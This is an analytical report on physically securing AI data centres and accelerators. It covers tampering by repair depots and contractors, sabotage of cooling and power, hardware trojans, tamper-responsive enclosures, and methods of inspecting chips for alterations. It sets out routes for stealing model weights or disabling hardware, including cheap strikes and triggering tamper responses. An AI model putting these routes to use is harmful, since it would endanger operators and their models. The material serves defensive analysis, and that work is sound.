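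A repair depot can tamper with a server without sending anyone to the data centre. It can alter a failed board while repairing it and return it to stock, and a technician will later install it without knowing about the change. The depot can't easily choose who gets the altered board if the stock serves many customers, but it knows its target if the board goes back to the company that sent it. The depot may also receive data that the owner forgot to erase.

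Breaking a machine takes less skill than bugging it. A contractor who services pumps or power equipment can stop hundreds of servers without touching one. Harris and Harris regard the small industrial computers that control power and cooling as an under-appreciated way for attackers to get in. An intruder who reaches the management network can also affect many machines. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review of existing standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, warns that a compromised BMC or other management system can cause problems across a whole cluster.

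An attacker can create the need for a repair. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes attackers who disrupt a critical service and wait for staff to bypass their own defences in the rush to restore it. Staff might connect debugging equipment to a system that is supposed to stay isolated.

### How often hardware fails

Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, which gives a rough idea of how often repairs might give someone a chance to tamper with hardware. There were fewer repair visits than interruptions, because software can often restart a job after a passing fault, and staff may leave a dead server switched off until they have several to fix.

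The figures do set a rough ceiling. If hardware caused 78% of all 466 interruptions, the share Meta gave for the unexpected ones, it caused about 363. If every one of those had permanently disabled one of the 16,000 accelerators, the yearly failure rate would have been:

363 × (365 ÷ 54) ÷ 16,000 ≈ 15%

The true rate must have been lower, since some faults were in other parts and some cleared after a restart. The run took place in 2024 on an older generation of hardware, so current racks may fail more or less often. But even a 5% annual rate would mean about 14 failed accelerators a day in a data centre with 100,000 of them, which is too many to treat each repair as a special event.

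### Shared buildings

In a colocation data centre, several companies rent space for their servers in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026) argue in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, an article in the national security publication Lawfare, that this arrangement gives foreign intelligence services easy access. An American AI developer's rack may stand next to that of a Chinese company, which Chinese law can require to help China's intelligence services. Short-term local contractors constantly swap servers. They argue that a tenant or technician with regular access could get past keycard doors, cameras and access logs, then plant a listening device or replace a part with an altered one.

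The access they describe is real, but they don't show that anyone has used it this way. Their one concrete case is a Chinese-owned facility in Wyoming that US officials closed in 2024 because it was near a nuclear missile base. They name no data centre where a neighbour or contractor altered a server. They report that colocation accounts for more than 90% of the world's public data centres but only about a fifth of computing capacity. Neither figure measures how much of the most valuable AI work happens in shared buildings.

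A device planted in the next rack would also struggle to steal a model by picking up leaked signals. According to RAND, many experts think that these signals, such as radio emissions or changes in power use, carry too little information to reveal a full set of weights. A device that recovered 1,000 bits per second would need about 250 years to collect a terabyte of weights, but only a quarter of a second to collect a 256-bit encryption key. The thief would then need an encrypted copy of the weights and a way to get it out of the facility.

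A company that moves to a building with no other tenants no longer has to trust neighbours, but it still has to trust contractors. Shah and Feldman want regulators to set minimum standards for access, staff screening and the vetting of hardware that enters buildings with sensitive AI projects. The United States has moved the other way. Shah and Feldman write that a January 2025 rule that would have required companies to keep model weights on separate servers from other companies' data is effectively dead. In early 2026 the government also shelved a draft measure to restrict the sale of Chinese equipment to US data centres.

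### The claim of a $20,000 attack

The Gladstone report claims that attackers with $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for more than six months. In November 2024, Harris and Harris went with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals to visit a data centre that housed AI clusters. One operator estimated that a strike could destroy a key component for under $20,000, provided the attacker already had the necessary parts. The site's security lead said recovery would take at least six months and perhaps a year.

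The claim therefore combines two people's estimates about one site. Both had relevant experience, but nobody carried out the attack or tested the recovery. Harris and Harris withheld the method and the component's name at their sources' request, which is reasonable but means outsiders cannot check the cost or the recovery time. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* repeats both figures from the same report and adds no second estimate.

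The claim about recovery time is more believable than the claim about low cost. Harris and Harris say that many critical components are on back-order for years, so an owner who lost one might wait a long time for a replacement. The attack's low cost may be due more to neglected precautions than to a permanent weakness. One of the operators said that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

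Other parts of the report rest on weaker evidence. Harris and Harris say that the Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70% of the world's BMC chips and that China should be expected to target it. That share would make ASPEED an attractive target, but they offer no evidence that anyone has compromised its chips. They also quote a former intelligence official who thinks the only guaranteed defence is to control the entire supply chain, from mining to installation. That would mean trusting domestic suppliers instead of foreign ones, but domestic staff could still turn dishonest.

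No change to the design of a server would prevent the attack on the data centre. Encryption and attestation protect what happens inside the machine, but its availability depends on equipment elsewhere in the building or outside it.

### Procedures and RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gave the industry a common scale for deciding how much protection is enough. It has five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

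| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Capable states, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

A dishonest technician acting alone belongs at SL3, and one working for a foreign intelligence service belongs at SL4 or SL5. RAND's recommendations for SL5, the highest level, include a completely isolated network, hardware that disables most forms of communication, and routine, rigorous inspection of devices. A former Israeli intelligence operative told Harris and Harris that meeting SL5 would be "really hard".

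When hardware is isolated from outside networks, the manufacturer's engineers can't log in remotely to diagnose a fault, so somebody has to enter the building with tools and data. RAND cites a report by the security company ESET on 17 families of malware that crossed into isolated networks on USB devices over 15 years. One expert told RAND that classified networks with automatic tests for leaks have about 300 unintended communications a year.

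Operators can limit what a single technician can do. A common rule requires two people at every repair, which changes the breaking coalition from {technician} to {technician, colleague}. The rule helps less if both work for the same contractor, and an honest colleague who can't tell a normal network card from an altered one adds little protection. Drawing spare parts at random from a large stock makes it harder for a depot to target one customer, much as Cisco's use of neutral shipping addresses made it harder for carriers. Requiring attestation before a repaired server rejoins the cluster would catch some altered firmware, but not an added circuit that leaves the firmware unchanged.

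RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, sets out a separate five-level scale for protecting research ideas, with controls on insiders and checks on suppliers beginning at level 3. It also recommends dividing ideas into compartments so that few people or places hold a complete one. Operators could apply this to maintenance by keeping the cooling contractor out of the server hall and the server technician off the management network.

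The SL5 Task Force is turning RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people take part, including decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* focuses on work that organisations must plan years ahead, such as building facilities and buying hardware. It takes its physical rules from those for the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence, and its supply-chain rules from existing NIST guidance. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists talks on the SL5 work and on a RAND standard for SL3, a lower level.

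As well as procedures, the task force calls for tamper protection around the accelerator's computing cores and memory, because data there are unencrypted while the chip works on them (chapter *Security Architecture*). It leaves open whether accelerators that meet the standard's hardware requirements will be available in time (chapter *Open Questions*).

### Seals and walls that record an intrusion

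The simplest enclosure is a closed case with a tamper-evident seal, which should break or change visibly when someone opens it. Seals are cheap and need no power, but their record is poor. Petrie and Aarne mention seals from the Cold War that attackers can apparently defeat. The cartons that the NSA opened and repackaged still reached their targets. A seal also reveals tampering only if someone inspects it, so its owner must trust the inspector as well as the seal's manufacturer.

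Petrie and Aarne think seals can still work in a large data centre, especially when combined with constant video surveillance. A skilled attacker might open one server without leaving a trace, but would find it much harder to do the same to a large fraction of the machines. That difficulty offers little protection if a model could leak from a single server.

In a stronger design, the enclosure wall contains a mesh of fine conductors, and the device derives a secret key from the mesh's electrical properties. The wall then acts as a physically unclonable function (PUF). Drilling through it changes those properties, so the device can no longer reproduce the key and can't sign attestation reports or decrypt the data that the key protects.

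A PUF wall needs no battery, because cutting it destroys the key even when the power is off. But Petrie and Aarne point out that deriving the key may take seconds, while an attack might need only a fraction of a second, so the wall may have to be combined with faster sensors. The key must also pass through ordinary wires and registers whenever the device uses it, and an attacker who probes them could read it. Designers can place those wires where nobody can reach them without first cutting the mesh.

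It is harder to make the loss of a key disable the accelerator. The key would have to protect something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. An attacker who once obtained an unencrypted copy of that firmware could use it in every opened machine, and one disloyal employee of the manufacturer could supply the copy. With a sealed enclosure, the owner depends less on technicians but must still trust the employees who can read the firmware.

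### Sensors that react

A tamper-responsive enclosure continuously monitors for intrusion. It can measure the resistance of a mesh or the capacitance of a conductor folded back and forth around the enclosure, both of which change when someone cuts or moves the material. Another method sends radio waves through the interior and checks whether their pattern has changed. Petrie and Aarne caution that the radio prototype they cite has been tested only against metal probes. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, voltage disturbances and unusual temperatures. A battery keeps the sensors working when mains power is off, including during transit.

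In *flexHEG*, a talk on the proposed open design, Davidad also wants the perimeter to emit ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise, so that outsiders can't pick up signals leaking through it. He argues that engineers should be able to list and block every route by which information could escape, because a volume has a limited surface and signals weaken with distance. However, he says that parts of the design remain unsolved, and that he is less sure about securing hardware against physical attack than about making software free of exploitable bugs.

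The enclosure's best response to an alarm depends on the attacker. Petrie and Aarne distinguish a covert adversary, who cheats only if it expects not to be caught, from an overt one, who breaks the rules openly. Evidence of tampering may be enough to deter a covert adversary. It won't deter a thief who doesn't mind discovery, so the right response is usually to erase the secret keys and data, leaving nothing readable in the opened machine. The machine must also report what happened so that nobody returns it to service. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send a signal that all is well, and that staff investigate any accelerator whose signal stops.

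Key erasure doesn't stop an owner who wants to break through the enclosure and keep using the chip without its restrictions. Petrie and Aarne propose permanently disabling the chip before such an attacker can reach the protective circuits. A stored electrical charge could destroy vulnerable parts of the chip, and this method could be added to existing products. Designers could also build in many antifuses, tiny links that connect permanently under high voltage, and make the chip work only while those links are open. Antifuses must be in the chip's design from the start. A more experimental idea is to place a heat-producing material on the chip's surface.

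### What the best certified devices prove

Banks and governments have long used small, sealed cryptographic processors to protect secret keys. FIPS 140 is the US government standard for testing such devices. Level 4, its highest rating, requires a protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases the device's unprotected secrets. The device must also withstand, or react to, abnormal voltages and temperatures.

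When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four devices on sale had a level 4 rating, all from IBM or a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM product. Neither company discloses much about its defences. Secrecy may slow an attacker, but it also prevents independent researchers from finding mistakes, so the lack of a published attack is weaker evidence of security than it would be for an open design.

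A certificate for a small processor also doesn't show that the same approach would work around an AI accelerator. The most obvious difference is heat. One NVIDIA B200 chip package gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and an unbroken wall around it must let that heat out.

Designers can put the protective layer between the chip and its cooler, where it must be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. Alternatively, they can enclose the cooler too and let air or liquid pass through the wall. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal foam that allows no straight path into the enclosure and whose exact shape a radio sensor can check. For liquid, a closed inner loop could pass its heat to a second loop at the boundary, so that no pipe leads from outside to the chip. Either arrangement would protect the machine better against probes than against shutdown, since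 anyone could still cut off the cooling from outside.

### AMD's tamper-resistant chips

On 12 November 2026, AMD announced a commercial chip with its own protective layer. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which reproduces the press release, the Versal TR devices have a second die full of sensors bonded to the back of the main one. The chip will not start if someone has tampered with this protection die or removed it.

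The back needs protection because manufacturers mount most fast chips face down. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that silicon is transparent to near-infrared light. An attacker who thins the exposed back can watch transistors switch, or disturb them with a laser, without touching the metal layers on the other side, where older shields are. AMD had recently acknowledged such an attack on an older family of its own programmable chips in *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (September 2026). It classed the attack as outside those chips' threat model and advised customers at high risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures.

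AMD's Versal TR builds part of that enclosure into the chip package. The French research institute CEA-Leti had already presented a shield for the back of a chip in 2017, but TechRadar reports that cost had limited the use of such protection. Customers could now buy it in a standard product. They could then trust the carrier and technician somewhat less, but they would still have to trust AMD, its factories, and anyone who makes or attaches the protection die.

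The devices are adaptive chips, which combine processors with programmable circuits, and AMD intends them for uses such as defence systems, financial technology and network equipment. They are not substitutes for data-centre accelerators. The fastest performs up to 369 trillion simple operations per second, less than a fifth of NVIDIA's figure for the H100. AMD expects to ship samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028, so nobody outside the company can test its claims yet. AMD states in a footnote that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified attacks.

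AMD still doesn't promise to protect its server processors against physical attacks. In September 2026 it again gave this reason when it declined to fix another physical attack, on servers with DDR5 memory. AMD can evidently build protection against some physical attacks, but it hasn't offered that protection to the cloud customers who most need to exclude an operator.

### Sealing a machine that needs repair

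An enclosure is most secure if nobody can ever open it, but accelerators fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 5% chance of failing within a year, independently of the others. For an enclosure with n accelerators, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

At a 5% annual failure rate per accelerator, the chance of at least one failure within a year is 34% for eight accelerators and 97.5% for a rack of 72. A sealed rack of that size would almost certainly contain a dead accelerator within a year.

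The owner can plan for this by including spares. If a rack of 72 has seven spares, the other 65 accelerators do the work, and the rack can remain closed until an eighth fails. The chance that it lasts a year is the sum, for k from 0 to 7, of:

C(72, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁷²⁻ᵏ

where C(72, k) is the number of ways to choose which k accelerators fail. The total is about 97%. With one spare among eight, the corresponding figure is 94%. Larger enclosures can share spares more efficiently, because the number of failures varies less in proportion to their size.

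But a year is short for such expensive hardware. An Epoch AI analysis cited by Petrie and Aarne suggests accelerators remain useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a newer generation appears. Over three years at the same failure rate, the rack with seven spares would have only about an 18% chance of staying closed. It would need 16 spares, more than a fifth of its accelerators, to raise that chance to 98%.

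These spares may cost more than developers would accept. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a security measure that adds 1% or 2% to their costs normally, 5% to satisfy regulators and perhaps 20% with strong support from senior leaders. Seven spares for 65 working accelerators add nearly 11% to the number of chips, and 16 spares for 56 add 29%. Not all of that is an extra cost, because the owner of an open rack also buys replacements, but the owner of a sealed rack must buy every spare in advance instead of waiting until something breaks.

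A rack with plenty of spare accelerators may still stop if one pump, power supply or network switch fails. Designers can duplicate these parts or leave them outside the wall, where technicians can reach them. The machine's software must also work around a failed accelerator. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier in NVIDIA's racks, which connect accelerators through central switches, than in Google's clusters, where each accelerator passes data to its neighbours in a grid.

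Enclosing each accelerator separately avoids most of the problem. When one fails, a technician replaces the sealed unit with another without opening either. An attacker who breaks into one enclosure also reaches only one chip. The drawbacks are that every connection between units needs encryption, and that the enclosure must closely fit each accelerator design, which takes longer to develop than a standard box around a tray or rack.

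The remaining option is to let an authorised repair depot open the enclosure, fix the machine, and seal it again with new keys. This saves hardware, but the depot must again be trusted, and with more power than before. Its staff would be allowed to open the one barrier meant to stop everyone else, and the new keys would make any tampering look like an approved repair.

### What a state could still open

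Petrie and Aarne write that defeating the best enclosures appears very difficult on the public evidence, but that nation-state attackers can probably do it. Against such attackers, they rely on the cost of repeating the attack for each device, which they concede is hard to estimate.

If breaking into one enclosure cost $1 million, breaking into 100,000 would cost $100 billion, not counting the time and the risk of discovery. That would seriously hinder a government that wants to free a whole data centre from restrictions built into its chips. It would hardly deter a government that wants to steal a valuable model, because it may need to open only one rack, and $1 million is far less than the model cost to train.

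An owner worried about theft should choose an enclosure by how much the first successful attack would cost, while one worried about large-scale tampering can accept an enclosure that experts know how to break, provided each attempt remains slow and expensive. The enclosure also gives guards and cameras time to detect an attack, since specialised laboratory equipment is hard to use in a busy server hall, although a state that controls the building could use it without difficulty.

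### Disablement as a means of sabotage

A mechanism that can destroy an accelerator when its enclosure detects tampering gives a saboteur a new way to attack it. The attacker only needs to trigger the tamper detection, whereas damaging every server in a rack without such a mechanism might require hours of undisturbed access.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors, any of which can trigger the response, so a thief can't prevent it by disabling a single part. With ten sensors, the thief must disable all ten, but a saboteur who controls one can destroy the machine. If three sensors must agree, the saboteur has to compromise three, but the thief only has to disable eight. Changing the number of sensors that must agree therefore can't improve protection against both. When any sensor can trigger the response, each sensor supplier is a breaking coalition of one for availability.

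The processor that commands the sensors creates a similar risk. The flexHEG design includes a guarantee processor, a small computer that checks whether the accelerator is following agreed rules. Petrie and Aarne note that buying several such processors from different manufacturers may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the chip. Anyone who can sign the processor's firmware would pose the same danger. Davidad requires that a flexHEG restrict its owner only under openly disclosed policies, with no secret way to shut the machine down, but the owner would need a way to confirm that the finished hardware meets this requirement.

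A single event that triggers many enclosures at once, such as a faulty update or a sudden rise in temperature, is probably a greater danger than random false alarms. If false alarms gave each of 100,000 separately enclosed accelerators a 0.1% chance a year of destroying itself, the owner would lose about 100 a year, compared with 5,000 from ordinary failures at the 5% rate. But if the designers had set the temperature sensors badly, a contractor who cut the cooling could turn a repairable fault into the permanent loss of every accelerator in the hall.

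When theft is the main concern, erasing the keys is safer than permanently disabling the hardware, because the owner can restore the keys and reload the model after a false alarm. Permanently disabling the hardware makes sense mainly when the owner might break the rules, and the owner then bears the risk of a malfunction for someone else's benefit.

An enclosure also protects whatever was inside when the manufacturer sealed it. If a foundry had planted a trojan or an assembler had altered a board, the owner could not open the machine to check without triggering the tamper response. Anyone who wants to examine the hardware must therefore do so before it is sealed, or sacrifice some of the sealed machines.

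## Inspecting chips and boards after manufacture

A malicious transistor looks like any of the billions around it, so an inspector examining a chip before it goes into a sealed machine must compare the chip with a golden reference, a record of what it should look like. The inspector can trust the result only as far as they trust whoever supplied that reference.

Inspectors may compare a chip with the designer's layout file or with a "golden chip", one trusted to be unaltered. The layout file records every shape the foundry was supposed to make, so it can expose a change by the foundry but not one by the designer. A golden chip is harder to get, because the most thorough way to show that a chip is unaltered is to strip it layer by layer and photograph each one. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that this destroys the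 chip. A laboratory that needs a working reference must therefore use a chip it has not fully examined and assume that it matches the ones it destroyed. If the trojan is in the foundry's masks, every chip in the batch has it, so comparing them with one another will not reveal it.

| Method | What the inspector compares | Destroys the chip? | What it can miss | Who must be trusted for the reference |
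|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional test | The chip's outputs with those the design predicts | No | Rare triggers, slow ageing, and leaks that leave the outputs correct | The designer |
| Power or electromagnetic measurement | The chip's signals with those of chips believed clean | No | Very small trojans, inactive ones, and any that the reference chips also contain | Whoever vouches for the reference chips |
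| Electron microscopy | Images of the chip's layers with the layout file | Yes | Exchanged cells that look alike, and most changes of dopant | The designer |
| X-ray imaging | Images of the interior with a layout file or another unit | Not in principle | Anything finer than the image can show | The designer, or the maker of the other unit |
| Analysis before fabrication | The circuit description with known trojans or security rules | No chip exists yet | Everything added later | Whoever supplies the examples or rules |

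A designer can also build circuits into the chip that monitor the rest of it for changes. The foundry must still be trusted, because it makes those circuits too and can alter them so that they never raise an alarm.

### A blind test with an electron microscope

In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany and Belgium published a test of how well electron microscopy finds altered circuits, carried out with Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the work. Dorschel's team later used the same images to study look-alike cells.

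One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed four chips during his doctorate, in 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. The team could not add trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead. His colleagues then searched for differences between the files and the chips without knowing what he had changed or where. An inspector comparing images with a layout faces the same task whether the chip or the layout was altered. But the test covered only changes that can be made in a layout file, so it provides little evidence about sabotage of the manufacturing process itself.

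The team prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods and took several thousand images of their lowest layers. Software aligned the images with the layouts and compared them cell by cell. It found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three it missed were on the 28 nm chip. It raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one per 3,000.

The following table covers the 24 changes in which Moos replaced one standard cell with another. It compares the original results with those of a newer method by Dorschel and colleagues, which locates a cell's vias (vertical metal connections) and raises an alarm if they fit another type of cell clearly better.

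| Chip | Exchanges found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Exchanges found by the newer method | False alarms with the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The newer method did badly on the 65 nm chip because bright marks in the images looked like vias. The older method compares the whole picture of a cell and is less affected by such marks. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both, since they fail for different reasons.

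Finding all 24 exchanges in the blind test shows only that microscopy works against an attacker who doesn't expect it, because the original team had picked the replacement cells at random. A competent saboteur would pick cells that look alike. When Dorschel's team simulated exchanges within the most similar pairs of cells, the newer method missed a large share of those for the five indistinguishable pairs in the 28 nm library. Even in the 65 nm library, it missed about half of the exchanges for two of the ten most similar pairs.

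Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum report that one speck of dust or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip, so a clean room and a microscope built for chip imaging should improve detection. This equipment still can't distinguish two cells whose vias are in identical positions. Microscopy that makes dopants visible might distinguish some of these cells, and could also reveal dopant-level trojans, but imaging an entire chip uniformly this way would be expensive.

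For the 28 nm chip, the analysis took only about a day on a laptop, plus two to four hours of human review. Most of the expense is in preparing and photographing the chip. Dorschel and colleagues therefore recommend that designers start with cheaper measures, such as protecting the files they send to the foundry and avoiding look-alike cells, and add microscopy where the need for assurance justifies it.

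### From 28 nanometres to current accelerators

TSMC makes NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell accelerators in 4 nm-class processes, several generations ahead of the process used for the newest chip in the blind test. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on an accelerator.

The number of cells would be a problem even if the images were just as good. Suppose an accelerator has a billion standard cells. At the 2023 rate of one false alarm per 3,000 cells, inspectors would have to check about 330,000 alarms by hand per chip. Dorschel's team expects newer processes to have more look-alike cells but is optimistic that its method will work on finer chips, provided the vias remain visible and still differ between types of cell.

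X-rays could in principle image a chip without stripping its layers or destroying it. In X-ray ptychography, researchers move a narrow beam across a sample in overlapping steps and record how the sample scatters it. A computer reconstructs an image from the scattering patterns, and images from many angles give a three-dimensional view of the wiring.

Researchers published high-resolution X-ray images of chips in 2017 and 2019, but making them required a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. In 2026 Dorschel and colleagues still described checking every chip this way as a theoretical possibility. Infrared imaging needs no synchrotron, but its resolution is too low to replace electron microscopy. A buyer who sent AI accelerators to a synchrotron would also have to trust its staff and the carriers to return the same chips unaltered.

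Ordinary X-ray machines are more useful for boards than for chips, because the parts and tracks on boards are far larger. X-rays can show a component added under a chip or an unexpected piece of silicon inside a familiar package. The inspector must compare the board with another board or a design file known to be correct, and must trust the board maker if it supplied that reference.

### Measuring power instead of opening the chip

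Every operation in a chip draws power, so added circuits or altered code may change its pattern of power use. Inspectors can also measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions, although Thummala and colleagues note that those readings depend on probe position and ambient noise. They chose power measurements for a method meant to screen large numbers of parts before slower forensic work.

Researchers trained two neural networks on 1,600 recordings of a microcontroller's power use as it ran an unaltered encryption program. One network produced imitation recordings, and the other learned to tell them from real ones. The second network could then score how unusual a new recording looked, without having seen any examples of tampering. The researchers used another 400 clean recordings to set the alarm threshold.

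On 2,000 recordings of altered firmware, the detector raised an alarm for 93.2% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and for 97.1% at a rate of 5%. The altered firmware contained four malicious changes, which the researchers also tested separately:

| Change to the firmware | Recordings detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Extra calculation triggered by a particular input | 100% |
| Delay added after encryption | 99.8% |
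| One bit flipped in every encrypted output | 52.6% |
| Hidden command that reveals a secret | 0% |

The hidden command went undetected because the test program never used it. A trojan that activates only on a rare trigger could be missed for the same reason, so the perfect score for the triggered calculation is surprising. Its trigger was one value of a single input byte, so random inputs would activate it in only about one encryption in 256. Either the test supplied the trigger far more often than that, or the detector picked up some other effect of the altered program. The flipped bit was much harder to detect from power measurements, but an ordinary functional test would catch it because every encrypted output would be wrong.

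The experiment did not test detection "at scale", as the paper's title claims. All the recordings came from one microcontroller in one session, so 93.2% is a share of recordings, and the share of altered devices that the method would catch is unknown. Chips of the same type differ slightly in their power use, and the detector has not been tested on that variation. It also needs retraining for each type of chip and test program, and possibly after a firmware update.

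False alarms matter more as the number of parts grows. If one part in a batch of 100,000 is altered and the 1% false-alarm rate holds for devices, the screen will flag about 1,000 clean parts for forensic examination, probably along with the altered one. That is far fewer than all 100,000, but at a week of forensic work each, they would keep a single laboratory busy for about 19 years.

An accelerator would be much harder to screen than a microcontroller, because the power used by a circuit as small as HAMLOCK's might be indistinguishable from normal variation between chips. The method also requires a set of genuine, unaltered devices for training, so the owner must trust whoever certifies them. If the foundry has put the same trojan in every chip, the detector will learn to treat the trojan's power use as normal.

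### Checking the design before fabrication

Engineers can avoid some of these limits by examining the circuit description before the chip is made. The file shows every wire, so they need no microscope. This check is especially useful for circuit blocks bought from other companies, because the supplier may be the saboteur and there may be no clean version to compare with.

*SALTY* (Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine-learning detector that needs no golden reference. The detector represents a circuit as a network of connected wires and examines the logic gates around each wire. It learns what the surroundings of trojan wires tend to look like from designs in which those wires are already known. A further step identifies which features led to each decision and changes some verdicts from clean to suspicious.

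The researchers tested SALTY on 16 public benchmark designs and kept closely related circuits out of its training so that it couldn't succeed by recognising a familiar design. On average, it detected 98.5% of the trojan wires and correctly passed 98.1% of the clean ones. The further step raised the detection rate from 93.3% to 98.5%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

Mahfuz and colleagues conclude that SALTY outperforms seven earlier detectors, but whether it does depends on how much false alarms matter. In their own comparison, GNN4Gate, an earlier detector, found only 90.4% of trojan wires but passed 99.9% of clean ones. In a block with a million clean wires, SALTY would raise nearly 19,000 false alarms at its average rate, against about 600 for GNN4Gate. The comparison isn't quite fair to SALTY, since GNN4Gate was trained on circuits related to those in its test.

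SALTY's false-alarm rate also varied widely between designs. Half of the 16 designs were versions of one small serial-port circuit, and these produced most of the false alarms. On the other eight, SALTY passed 99.94% of clean wires. At that rate, the 19,000 false alarms would fall to about 600. Missing a few trojan wires may not matter much either, because an engineer who investigates one suspicious wire may find the rest.

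These benchmarks are tiny compared with an accelerator, and their trojans have all been published by researchers. A dishonest supplier could run the detector on its own block and revise the trojan until the detector no longer flagged it. A foundry wouldn't need to do that, because it receives the design after the check is over.

Engineers can instead compare a design with a rule about what it should do. Hasan and colleagues did this for the NVDLA module that accepted requests without proof of authority. Their automated workflow used language models to list what needed protection, propose threats and write tests, then ran the tests in simulation. The rule was that unauthorised requests should fail, so the engineers didn't need to know what a trojan looks like or whether anyone had meant harm. They could propose adding the missing check before fabrication, when a correction is still relatively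 cheap.

### Apple's inspected servers

Apple inspects every server for Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for a customer's phone or computer. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, staff at the factory record each server's components and take high-resolution images of them, then seal the server and activate a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams compare data from independent sources while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Only a server that passes receives a certificate for its keys, and customers' devices will not send data to a server without one.

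These checks make it much harder for a carrier to add or replace a component without an accomplice. They offer less protection against the assembler, who has access before anyone takes the images. Apple's announcement doesn't specify the kind of imaging or the smallest change it can detect. Images of components would be unlikely to reveal a trojan inside a chip, so the foundry must still be trusted.

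Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker might still alter a few servers, and tries to make those servers less useful to the attacker. A request carries no information that identifies the customer, and a relay run by another company hides the customer's internet address. The device encrypts each request so that only a small group of servers can decrypt it. An attacker who altered one server would therefore receive a small share of requests and could not choose whose.

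This works well for requests because they are spread over many machines. It would do little to protect model weights. A server has to hold the weights it uses, so each server that runs the whole model has a complete copy, and a thief could get the model from any one of them.

Apple publishes the software for every production server, so researchers can compare it with what the servers attest to running. They can't check the hardware inspection themselves, so customers have to rely on Apple, the observer (whom the announcement doesn't name) and an independent auditor. The auditor's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) judged Apple's controls over the approval of servers effective from May 2025 to April 2026, but did not assess physical security at the outside data centres that Apple also uses. The observer makes it harder for one dishonest team to approve an altered server, but Apple could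 still break confidentiality without the observer's help, because it also designs the main chip and issues the certificates.

In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to NVIDIA accelerators in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a record of every machine in that fleet, to which entries can be added but not removed. For components that could leak customers' data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An attacker with only one vendor's key should therefore be unable to forge the whole attestation, whereas the TEE.fail researchers needed only Intel's key. The record could expose a machine that doesn't belong to the fleet. Neither measure would reveal a circuit added to a machine that does belong, and the announcement mentions no imaging of Google's servers.

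### How many chips to inspect

Apple can photograph all its servers because photographs do no damage. An owner who wants to examine the circuits inside accelerators with an electron microscope has to choose a sample. Suppose that a fraction f of the chips is altered and that the inspector picks n at random. Each has a probability of 1 − f of being clean, so if the inspection never misses a trojan, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about:

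1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table applies this to a fleet of 100,000 accelerators.

| Altered chips | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 100% | 1 |
| 1,000 (f = 1%) | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 (f = 0.1%) | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 (f = 0.001%) | 0.3% | 95,000 |

The last figure is calculated differently because the formula works only when the sample is a small part of the fleet. When only one chip is altered, the chance of picking it is the sample size divided by 100,000, so the owner would have to destroy 95,000 accelerators for a 95% chance of finding it.

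Sampling protects well against sabotage of the whole fleet, such as a trojan in the foundry's masks meant to halt a training run. A foundry that fears exposure has good reason not to try this if customers occasionally examine even one chip thoroughly. Sampling offers almost no protection against one altered machine that leaks the weights.

Inspecting a sample of 300 chips would destroy 0.3% of the fleet, which is less than the 1% to 2% that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would normally pay for security. The laboratory work may be a greater obstacle, since at one week per chip it would take a single laboratory nearly six years.

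Real inspections also miss things. If an inspection detects an altered chip with probability d, and each miss is independent of the others, the formula becomes:

1 − (1 − d × f)ⁿ

If 1% of chips have been tampered with and inspection catches a tampered chip only half the time, a random sample of 300 chips has a 78% chance of revealing the tampering, compared with 95% if inspection caught every tampered chip it examined. Inspecting about 600 chips brings the chance back to 95%.

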